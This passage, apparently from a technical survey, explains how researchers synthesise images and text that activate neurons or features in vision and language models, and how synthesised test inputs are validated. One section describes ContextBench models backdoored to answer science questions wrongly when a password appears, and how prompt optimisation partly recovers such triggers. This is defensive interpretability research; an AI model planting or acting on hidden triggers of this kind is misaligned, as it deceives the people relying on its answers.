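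This penalty treats every pixel separately, so it can't distinguish speckle from a smooth shape. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with brightnesses of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8. Rearranging the same values as 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 reduces it to 0.6. Some versions square each difference, which penalises a sharp edge more than a gradual change. The edge in the second row then adds 0.36 to the penalty, but a ramp of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 adds only 0.12, so the search tends to blur edges.

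Yosinski and colleagues repeatedly blurred the image during the search. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) object that such methods suppress real detail along with the noise. Smoothing the gradient instead of the image suppresses less detail, because fine detail can still build up if the gradient points the same way at every step.

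Another method is to randomly shift the image by a few pixels, or slightly rotate or rescale it, before computing each gradient, so only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes keep growing. In the earlier example with 784 weights of 0.05 or −0.05, a matching speckle added 3.92 to the neuron's total. If the signs of the weights vary randomly from pixel to pixel, the same speckle moved by one pixel typically changes the total by only about 0.14. A one-pixel shift would barely affect a broad shape.

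These methods are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and combines penalties on the size of pixel values and on total variation with random transformations.

### Searching by frequency

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Low-frequency waves form broad areas of light and shade, and high-frequency waves form fine detail. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert let the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels:

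$$\mathbf{z}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{z}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathbf{w} \odot \mathbf{z}))\big)\right]$$

Here **z** is the list of waves, and **w** multiplies each one by a weight that is larger for low frequencies. The inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result into pixels, τ is a random shift or similar change, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such changes. The weights make the search favour broad shapes but still allow detail.

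Fel and colleagues report that this approach needed at least a dozen kinds of random change to work on an older network, and that it failed on newer, deeper ones whatever changes they added. When they applied it to a vision transformer, the images had far more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs.

Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

$$\boldsymbol{\varphi}^* = \arg\max_{\boldsymbol{\varphi}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathbf{r}\, e^{i\boldsymbol{\varphi}}))\big)\right]$$

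The magnitudes **r** are averages over ImageNet photographs, so the search can't add extra high-frequency noise. This choice relies on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO needs only two random changes, added noise and cropping.

On three large classifiers, MACO's images had FIDs of 231, 242 and 313, compared with 250, 258 and 318 for the earlier frequency method. MACO's images were closer to real photographs, but still far from them. Other classifiers also recognised MACO's images more often. VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90% of the images that MACO made for a ResNet, compared with 20% for the earlier method.

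Fel and colleagues then showed 174 people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and asked which copy would activate a neuron more. Participants who also saw MACO's synthesised images for that neuron did better than those who saw images from the earlier method. The latter group did not do significantly better than participants who saw no synthesised images.

An image with a natural spectrum can still be unnatural. For example, combining random phases with ImageNet's average magnitudes gives a cloudy texture with no objects. MACO's constraint also excludes some real photographs. A foggy scene has weaker high frequencies than average because fog removes fine detail, so MACO could not reproduce it exactly.

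*VITAL* (2025) matches the network's internal activations for the synthesised image to those for real images. It sorts both sets of values and reduces the difference between the sorted lists. In two user studies, its images were easier to interpret than those of other methods, though some resembled paintings.

### Searching the code of an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a much stronger prior. They searched the input of an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture:

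$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{y}} \; a(G(\mathbf{y})) - \lambda \lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert$$

Here **y** is the code, G is the generator, and λ is a weight of 0.005. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations in one layer of a classifier called CaffeNet. Its training rewarded pictures that were close to the original, produced similar activations, and were classified as real by another network trained to spot artificial images.

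At each step, the generator turns the current code into an image, and the network under test computes the neuron's activation. Backpropagation then finds the slope of the activation with respect to each pixel, as in ordinary activation maximisation. It continues back through the generator to find how each number in the code affects those pixels. The slope for one number, $y_j$, combines the two effects over every pixel $x_p$:

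$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial y_j} = \sum_p \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p}\, \frac{\partial x_p}{\partial y_j}$$

The program uses these slopes to update the code and leaves the weights of both networks unchanged.

Suppose a generator turns a single-number code, y, into two pixels with brightnesses of 0.8y and 0.5y. For the two-pixel neuron, the slope of the activation with respect to y is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the search increases y. This also brightens the second pixel, which on its own lowers the activation, because the generator can't change one pixel without the other. For the same reason, a generator trained on photographs in which lawnmowers nearly always appear on grass may add grass to a lawnmower, whether or not the neuron responds to grass.

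The search could also push the code to values that no photograph produces, where the generator's training does not constrain its output. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues ran real images through CaffeNet and measured the standard deviation, σ, of each number in the code. During the search they clipped each number to between 0 and 3σ. The lower limit is zero because the numbers are ReLU activations. Clipping improved the images substantially, but it limits each number separately. If one number were high for beaks and another for wheels, a code could set both high and stay within the limits, even if no photograph did.

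Codes from CaffeNet's fully connected layers gave coherent objects, while codes from its convolutional layers gave repeated fragments. The generator transferred well to a network of similar design that recognises places, but the images became less convincing as the target network's design differed more from CaffeNet's. The researchers picked the search settings that gave the best-looking images, so the published pictures show the method at its best. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

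Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the pictures reflected the neurons or the generator by training three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. One classifier's altered photographs had shuffled quarters, another's had swapped colour channels and the third's were blurred. The same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours or blurred details for the neurons that had learned the altered classes. A search with a strong prior can therefore reveal some unnatural features. But these alterations affected whole photographs, so the test doesn't show that the generator could draw a small artificial pattern in one corner.

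The researchers also tried to activate two neurons at once. When the search simply added their activations, one neuron often dominated, so they subtracted a penalty for the gap between the two. This is the same idea as the gap term in MGA, published years earlier. With the penalty, a search for "brambling" (a small bird) and "dining table" produced an image of a bird sitting on a table. MGA could use a generator in the same way, by computing its objective on G(**y**) and changing the code instead of the pixels. The result would probably look more natural, though the generator might be unable to produce any image that activates the whole pathway.

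### Learning which codes are likely

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2017) added a learned prior on the code. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, identify this prior as a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise. Its correction to an unusual code points towards more typical codes, so the search can account for combinations of numbers that belong together. In general, such a search climbs

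$$a(G(\mathbf{y})) + \lambda \log p(\mathbf{y})$$

where p(**y**) is how probable the prior considers the code.

Mishra and colleagues applied this objective to a network that detects singing in recordings. Their generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from real data. Each code is 128 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, so log p(**y**) is a constant minus half the squared length of the code. The most probable single code is therefore all zeros, although random codes typically have a length of about 11, the square root of 128. Too much weight on the prior pulls the search towards zero, where random codes almost never fall.

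They also proposed a way to choose λ, the step size and the number of steps without judging each result by eye. For each of 27 combinations of these settings, they compared the activations of 50 synthesised excerpts with those of the 50 real excerpts that activated the neuron most. The best combination made only small changes to the generator's initial output. The worst produced activations of up to 78 and peak sound energies about ten times those in real recordings.

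A tester could use the same idea to aim for an activation that real inputs reach instead of maximising the activation, but this alone would not make the result realistic.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and they produce a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often guided by a written prompt. DiffExplainer, an early method for activating neurons with these models, adjusted a prompt made of numbers, which need not correspond to any words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for actual words whose pictures activate the target neurons. Gradients flow from the target neurons through the picture and the diffusion model to a language model that fills in the blanks in a prompt.

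On 30 ImageNet classes, DEXTER's images activated the intended class about 75% of the time, compared with 40% for DiffExplainer and 65% for a prompt containing only the class name. The search hardly helped for classes where the classifier relied on the object itself (88% against 86% for the class name), but it helped more where the classifier relied on misleading context (63% against 43%). In the class "dog sled", for instance, none of the five most important features included a sled. A tester could then look for real photographs of the same background without a sled. But finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class, and a prompt can't easily describe a texture that has no name.

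Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, remove the prompt from the search. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw images from the distribution

$$q(\mathbf{x}) \propto p(\mathbf{x})\, e^{\beta a(\mathbf{x})}$$

where p(**x**) describes natural images and β sets the strength of the guidance. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p.

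Suppose 90% of natural images leave a neuron at 0, 9% raise it to 1, and 1% raise it to 3. With β = 1, the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. With β = 2, they become 16%, 12% and 72%. Increasing β makes the strongly activating images more common, but it can't produce a kind of image that has zero probability under p.

In practice, a diffusion model stands in for p. At every denoising step, the program predicts the finished image, computes how to increase the activation on that prediction, and shifts the unfinished image slightly in that direction.

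Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of the image network DINOv3, where a feature is a learned pattern of activity across many neurons. They adjusted the methods to reach similar activations. Four people who didn't know which method had made the images rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. The study was small, and as Zhou and colleagues stress, images can show a clear concept without being realistic. EnergyDPS also takes more time and memory than searches that optimise an image directly.

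*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises the features of the diffusion model itself by gradient ascent on a compressed version of an image. The search starts from an image that the model generated with the target feature artificially strengthened, so the feature is already present at the start.

### Generators built for testing

Software testers have used similar generators to look for failures, usually without targeting particular neurons. Sinvad (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress a real test image into a code, changes the code, rebuilds an image from it, and checks how the classifier responds. Feature Perturbations (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) instead alters values inside a GAN that also receives the intended class. It keeps the altered values within the range seen in training, similar to the limits on codes described above.

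DeepJanus (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) uses a hand-built model of the domain. It represents a handwritten digit as a vector drawing, a set of curves whose shape depends on a few control points. Moving a point bends a stroke, and the program converts the drawing back into pixels. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar digits where the network classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly. Every change alters a stroke, so this representation can't produce scattered speckle or reveal a failure caused by dust on a scanner. A bent stroke can still change the correct label, and few domains have such a simple drawing model.

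The studies behind these tools used different search algorithms and settings, so their results are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) tested VAEs, GANs and diffusion models within the same search. The five tasks were MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and two ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas). For each task and type of generator, the researchers created 100 starting images and discarded those the classifier got wrong.

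A genetic algorithm then randomly changed the codes, kept the most promising, and recombined them. Its objective was to minimise the classifier's confidence in the intended class minus its highest confidence in any other class, where a negative value means a misclassification. Each search ran for up to 250 rounds with 25 codes per round, and restricted the codes to the limits seen in training. A tester could replace this objective with the activation of a pathway.

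With larger changes, every generator caused misclassifications from at least 97% of the usable starting images, so failure counts alone are of little use for judging the generators. The researchers therefore asked 364 people to label the failures, with two people assessing each image. An image counted as valid only if both assessors placed it in the domain. The table gives the number of valid failures that still belonged to the intended class, out of 100 starting images. The first figure in each cell is for small changes to the code, and the second is for changes ten times as large.

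| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| SVHN | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

Diffusion models did best on photographs, while GANs and VAEs did better on digits when the changes were large. The advantage of diffusion models on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, they produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving inputs as GANs, but the figures are 37 for diffusion models and 5 for GANs, so the ratio is about seven and 32 is the difference.

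Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger changes generally make images less valid or less likely to keep their labels. On SVHN, however, the diffusion model's count fell from 15 to 4, which is a reason not to rely on this finding.

The generators in the comparison differed in more than type. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, already trained on a huge collection of images before the researchers adapted it to each task. The VAEs started from real test images, while the other generators started from images they had generated. The size of each change was a fraction of the generator's code range, and the same fraction can alter one generator's image much more than another's.

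Speed may still determine which generator to use for simple tasks. On MNIST, the VAE took 0.27 milliseconds to produce an image and the diffusion model took nearly a second. Generating 25 images in each of 250 rounds, one at a time, would take under two seconds with the VAE and about 100 minutes with the diffusion model. *GIFTbench* (Riccio, 2026) has since combined the three types of generator and a genetic search in a tool that requires less programming.

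### Fidelity to the neuron against naturalness

Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off between activation and naturalness in MACO. When they removed the random crops and noise from the search, the average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs, with the FID worsening from 208 to 325.

Neither a weak nor a strong prior makes an image more faithful in every respect. With a weak prior, nearly everything in the picture comes from the network's gradient, so even strange speckle is evidence of what drives the neuron. With a strong prior, the content may come from the generator, and Fel and colleagues argue that its contribution then cannot be separated from the classifier's. Nguyen and colleagues' altered classes show that it sometimes can be, but their lawnmower example supports the objection. They suggest that grass in a synthesised picture is evidence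 that the "lawnmower" neuron responds to grass. However, their generator had learned from the same kind of photographs as the classifier, so it could have supplied the grass by itself. A tester could check by replacing the grass with a plain floor and measuring the activation again.

Strong priors can also hide faults. Suppose, as before, that a network has learned to read any 7 with a white square in one corner as a 1. A generator trained on ordinary digits has probably never produced such a square, so a search through its codes could miss the fault. A pixel search could find it, though the square might be hard to recognise among the speckle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in EnergyDPS, whose natural prior may miss unnatural evidence that affects the network's output.

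One reply is to run the search with several priors and compare the results. If grass appears with MACO, a GAN and a diffusion model, it is less likely to be a quirk of one prior. This works better for confirming a feature than for ruling one out, because generators trained on similar photographs fail to produce the same things. Varying the starting point is a weaker check. Carnemolla and colleagues started some searches with misleading words, such as "lion" for a tiger, and still recovered features of the right class. But every search used the same diffusion model, so the test couldn't detect features that the model is unable to draw.

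The right prior depends on the purpose of the test. A security team looking for a planted trigger should start with a weak prior, since an attacker can choose an input that no camera would record. Someone testing a postal scanner for everyday errors would do better with a generator trained on recent envelopes, or a drawing model like the one in DeepJanus. A general photograph generator would be a poor choice for medical scans, even if its pictures look realistic.

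To locate a fault, it makes sense to use both kinds of prior on the same pathway with similar target activations. If only the weakly constrained images fail, the tester has found a vulnerability to unusual inputs, but not yet an error on ordinary ones. If the generator's images fail too, the tester still needs to have people confirm the images' labels and to run a control with random pathways.

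## Synthesising text that activates parts of a language model

Words can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can, so researchers who synthesise text for a neuron in a language model use the gradient only to choose candidate changes, then test each one by running the model. The prompts that activate a neuron most are often gibberish, so several methods penalise improbable text, much as a natural-image prior penalises speckle. A prompt can still incur little penalty and be something nobody would write.

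### Why small steps fail

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of learned numbers, called an embedding. Gradient ascent can change these numbers gradually, but almost none of the lists it produces match the embedding of any token.

Suppose a vocabulary has five words with embeddings of two numbers each, and a neuron's activation depends on the embedding (x, y) of one word in the prompt:

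$$a = 4x - x^2 + y$$

The word is currently "table", at (0, 1), where the activation is 1 and the slopes are 4 and 1. A step of size 0.1 therefore leads to (0.4, 1.1). The nearest word is still "table", so rounding to it undoes the step. After twenty steps without rounding, the search reaches about (1.98, 3), where the activation is 7. The nearest word is now "lamp", at (0, 2), which has an activation of only 2, while "dog", at (2, 0), has an activation of 4.

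Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) cite this problem in *Fluent dreaming for language models* as a reason to search over tokens directly. Earlier researchers had optimised embeddings for the language model BERT and found that the nearest tokens could activate the target only weakly.

### Ranking token swaps

The gradient can still estimate what would happen if one token replaced another. If **g** is the gradient at the current embedding, the estimated change in activation is

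$$\Delta a \approx \mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{old}})$$

For "table", **g** is (4, 1). The table compares the estimates with the true changes.

| New word | Embedding | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | (4, 1) | +16 | 0 |
| dog | (2, 0) | +7 | +3 |
| cat | (1, 0) | +3 | +2 |
| lamp | (0, 2) | +1 | +1 |

"Wolf" ranks first but doesn't help at all. The estimate assumes that the slope stays at 4 all the way to the new word, but the slope falls to zero at x = 2 and then becomes negative. A program that evaluates the top two candidates exactly will choose "dog".

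This approach is practical because one backward pass gives the gradient at every position in the prompt, which is enough to estimate the effect of swapping in any token from the vocabulary. Computing the exact effect takes a separate run of the model for each swap, so Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on adversarial prompts, tests a random sample of the highest-ranked swaps and keeps the best.

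*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how good the estimates are in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Among the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, the swaps that increased activation were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest increases were concentrated near the top. The estimates also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. The ranking is therefore better than chance, but too noisy to replace exact evaluation.

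### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson and colleagues extended GCG into evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which searches for prompts that are both activating and fluent. For a prompt **t** of *n* tokens, it maximises

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = a(\mathbf{t}) - \lambda H(\mathbf{t}), \qquad H(\mathbf{t}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token based on the tokens before it. H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable. Papers often report the perplexity, $e^H$, instead. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50 and the cross-entropy about 3.9.

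No single λ suits every neuron, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 and keeps the best prompt for each. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token for one of the 512 highest-ranked alternatives at that position. It then runs the model on all 256 variants and selects the best for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt to escape local maxima. A full search runs for 300 rounds, tests 76,800 variants and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

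EPO produces a set of prompts with different trade-offs between activation and fluency. No prompt in the set is both less activating and less fluent than another. The table shows three of the prompts it found for a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and the scores they would receive for two values of λ.

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
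|---|---|---|---|---|
| "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 57 | 4.21 | 0.56 |
| "TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un" | 6.00 | 642 | 5.35 | −0.46 |
| "WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 6.75 | 5,928 | 5.88 | −1.94 |

The first prompt scores highest with λ = 1, and the last scores highest with λ = 0.1. All three prompts contain the phrase about not escaping entirely, which suggests that the neuron responds to that phrase, while the rest of the text may be filler.

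Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in layer 10 more closely by running EPO 60 times from random 12-token prompts. The neuron's activation exceeded 5 almost only for phrases that introduce examples, including "i.e.", "for example" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responded even more strongly to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which a search of real text would be unlikely to find. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a tester who ran EPO only once might have missed the pattern.

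### Searching for interpretable features

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often target the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a network trained to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each feature is one of these directions, a weighted combination of activations, and it often corresponds to one recognisable concept. A feature's strength is a single number, so EPO can maximise it in the same way as a neuron's activation.

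*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that rewrite a text to activate a feature or change a model's output while keeping the text fluent. Its 715 tasks consist of 205 SAE features, 500 story tasks and ten models with hidden triggers. The story tasks come from only 100 stories, each with five target words, and the main evaluation uses one word per story.

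Changing one token at a time often leaves EPO's search stuck, so the researchers also proposed two variants. EPO-Assist periodically shows the current prompts to GPT-4o, which writes more natural versions for EPO to refine. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and a random selection of others, then has another language model fill in the rest.

For comparison, they gave GPT-4o a description of each feature and the corpus passages that activated it most, and asked it to write new text. They divided every activation by the highest found in the corpus, and counted only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The published results cover the 102 features from Gemma 2 2B.

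| Method | Average relative activation | Features on which it beat the corpus passages |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 17% |
| Corpus passages | 0.85 | – |

The averages may be unreliable. No corpus passage should score above 1, yet one scored 35.38, so the researchers can't have measured the two activations consistently for every feature. The win rates are more reliable because they compare methods on the same feature. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of features, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, so the improvement may be small.

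The synthesised text's lead over real text also depends on how activation is measured. The table scores each text by its most strongly activating token. When the researchers optimised and scored the average over all tokens instead, EPO beat the corpus passages on 67% of features, and EPO-Inpainting beat them on only 50%. A synthesised text may therefore contain one token that activates the feature extremely strongly without expressing the feature's concept more strongly overall than real text does.

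Another weakness appears in the story tasks, where the search may rewrite one sentence to make the model predict a different word later in the story. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO simply inserted the target word in eight, and EPO-Assist did so in two. In a story about a healthcare plan, EPO made "rash" more likely by mentioning shingles, although the story called for "rash" meaning hasty. A filter can exclude the target word but can't detect every change of meaning.

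EPO also rarely found hidden triggers, the text equivalent of neural Trojans. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared. When EPO optimised the model's output, about 5% of its results contained the one-token password "flower", and none contained the full two- or three-token passwords. EPO swaps one token at a time, which makes a longer password hard to find if the output changes only once the whole phrase is present.

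Optimising for an internal target worked much better on a model whose trigger was a log suggesting an audit. The researchers used labelled examples to find a direction in the model's activations that indicated the trigger. Prompts optimised for that direction caused the wrong answers nearly every time. A tester looking for an unknown trigger has no labelled examples of it.

### Why the comparisons disagree

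Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. Their own method, ADAPT, first builds prompts by adding tokens that the model considers likely and keeping the best results. It then alternates between token swaps ranked by gradient and token swaps drawn from the model's predictions. During this stage, it develops several groups of prompts separately. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features and a higher activation than EPO on 79%.

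GCG beat EPO on 63% of features in that study but lost to it on 92% in *ContextBench*. Differences in how the studies scored prompts and ran GCG explain much of the gap. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when scoring, and their version of GCG optimised six prompts independently. Graham and colleagues gave GCG a single prompt per run and excluded outputs outside their fluency limits, including most of GCG's. EPO is better at finding fluent prompts, but a tester who only wants high activation may do better with several independent GCG searches.

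Fluency may matter less for explaining a feature than for testing a model. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the expected pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change their ratings. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly were usually easier to interpret, even when they weren't grammatical.

### Activating two features at once

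Text searches face the same problem as image searches with several targets: one target can dominate. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, addressed it by combining two activations, a and b, as

$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

Activations of 4 and 4 score 4,096, 7 and 1 score about 2,840, and 8 and 0 score 8. A plain sum would give 8 in all three cases. Like the gap term in multi-stage gradient ascent, this formula favours balanced activations, but raising either activation always increases the score.

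In GPT-2 Small, Shabalin and colleagues tried to find a prompt that activated both a feature for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman. EPO activated both strongly on the same token, but only after they had reduced the fluency penalty almost to zero. For comparison, they spent a few minutes writing a prompt by hand. It contained the phrase "legalized Wonder-weed" and activated the two features on different tokens. Cardoso and colleagues used the same formula and found that some pairs of features could not be strongly active at the same position, particularly when each responded only to a few specific words. A search combining features for Marvel films and magnets was more successful, and produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

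Neither experiment targeted a pathway through several layers, and Cardoso and colleagues leave such targets to future work. A pathway in a language model can also span several tokens, because a feature that is active on one token can influence the computation at a later one. Requiring every target to be active on the same token could therefore exclude natural sentences that use the pathway.

### Fluency as a stand-in for realism

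Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token passages from the Pile, a large text collection, had an average cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1 under Pythia-12B. They treated prompts below 6, about two standard deviations above the average, as resembling ordinary text. EPO produced the prompt "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", which has a perplexity of 82. This corresponds to a cross-entropy of 4.4, well below 6, but it's hard to imagine anyone typing the prompt. The Pile contains code, lists and sentences cut off in the middle, so a fragment can have a typical cross-entropy without making sense.

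*ContextBench* sets an even looser upper limit, a cross-entropy of 9, which is a perplexity of about 8,100. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable, but by Pythia's figures a prompt at that limit would be nearly five standard deviations above the average.

Graham and colleagues checked their measure against human judgement. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from the story task, and sentences with lower cross-entropy tended to get higher average ratings (rank correlation 0.94). This is good evidence that cross-entropy tracks how natural a sentence sounds, at least in that task. But the raters didn't judge whether anyone would send the sentence to a model. A message full of typing errors may be less fluent than a synthesised one but far more common.

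The most fluent prompt isn't a typical one. Shabalin and colleagues point out that maximising fluency is different from drawing prompts from the language model's distribution. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence contains about 40 tails. Likewise, text with the lowest cross-entropy is often repetitive, so Graham and colleagues also set a lower limit on cross-entropy.

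Quirks of the model that measures fluency can also distort the penalty. At the very start of a text, the Gemma model used by Shabalin and colleagues gave high probabilities to fragments such as "increa" and "secon", so these dominated the first position of the synthesised prompts. The researchers solved this by starting every prompt with the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The penalty then depends on how likely the text is as a user's message, which is closer to deployment conditions. A tester with access to real messages could bring it closer still by training the fluency model on them.

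Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to find prompts that reduce traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They explicitly do not treat low cross-entropy as a sign of readability. The most effective prompts were often fragmented or mixed several languages. Starting from a short natural phrase, such as a request to answer honestly, produced more fluent prompts without much loss of effect. As with images, a realistic start helps, but it also keeps the search closer to what the tester already had in mind.

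### Searching real text instead

The main alternative is to run the model on a large corpus and record the passages that activate the target most. These passages are real text, though some may be nonsense. This method also takes little computation per target, because one pass through the corpus can cover thousands of features. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature, so covering all 16,384 features of one Gemma autoencoder would take about 15 days on one graphics card.

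Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a search of 100 million tokens from the Pile, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. EPO reached higher activations when the prompts didn't have to be fluent. With cross-entropy limited to 6, the corpus search reached slightly higher activations. A tester may therefore gain little by synthesising fluent prompts for targets that ordinary text can activate.

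However, a narrow corpus can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, each corpus suggested a clear but different explanation. In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates; and in novels, they described people taking out or handing over objects.

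The researchers repeated this with 25 neurons and four collections of text, and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-ranked and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the top-ranked sets for random directions, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning.

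Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one small cluster and share a topic, whether or not the neuron detects that topic. The annotators may also have seen patterns that weren't there. The researchers recommend testing any explanation on several collections.

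Synthesised prompts can reveal when a corpus has suggested too narrow an explanation. In *ContextBench*, the top passages for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Test sentences written by a language model are less independent of the existing explanation. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) gives a model a description of a feature and prompts it to write some sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not. These may sound natural, but if the description is wrong, they will test the wrong idea. GPT-4o's low scores in *ContextBench* came partly from misleading descriptions.

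The highest activations can also mislead, whether the text is synthesised or real. The "example" neuron in Pythia responded to many other kinds of text at activations below 5, and these weaker activations may be far more common in use. A tester could record how strongly real messages activate the neuron and read samples from across that range. Searching the same messages for "exmaple" and "ie for example" would show whether these phrases, found with EPO, ever occur in practice.

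## Checking whether a synthesised input is valid and realistic

A search can return far more apparent failures than anyone can inspect, sometimes thousands, so testers usually apply the fastest checks first. Measuring an input's distance from its seed takes almost no time. Running a validator, a program that accepts or rejects inputs as belonging to the domain, takes a little longer. People can then label a sample of the remaining inputs, and testers can check field records for similar ones. Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from images.

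### Distance from the seed

A distance limit can reject images that the search has ruined. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found that DeepXplore's lighting rule turned some seeds almost completely white or black. They point out that the pixel-based tools they tested either set no limit or limit each change separately, so small changes can still build up.

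Distance is much less useful for images that have changed moderately. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 similarity measures with people's verdicts on two sets of altered images. The first set had 6,493 photographs of power-line equipment to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. The second had 1,574 CIFAR-10 photographs with changes such as frost or lower contrast.

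The average squared difference between pixels correlated only weakly with validity on the power-line photographs (−0.23) and hardly at all on CIFAR-10 (0.04). Comparing features from a pretrained network gave a correlation of 0.78 on the power-line photographs but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. A threshold that works in one domain may therefore be useless in another.

### Distribution-aware validation

The two best-known validators both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), the type of network that Sinvad uses. A VAE compresses an image into a code, then rebuilds the image from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Because the code is much shorter than the image, the network relies on patterns that are common in its training data. A VAE trained on digits can therefore rebuild a curved stroke well, but it will usually rebuild a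 shoe poorly.

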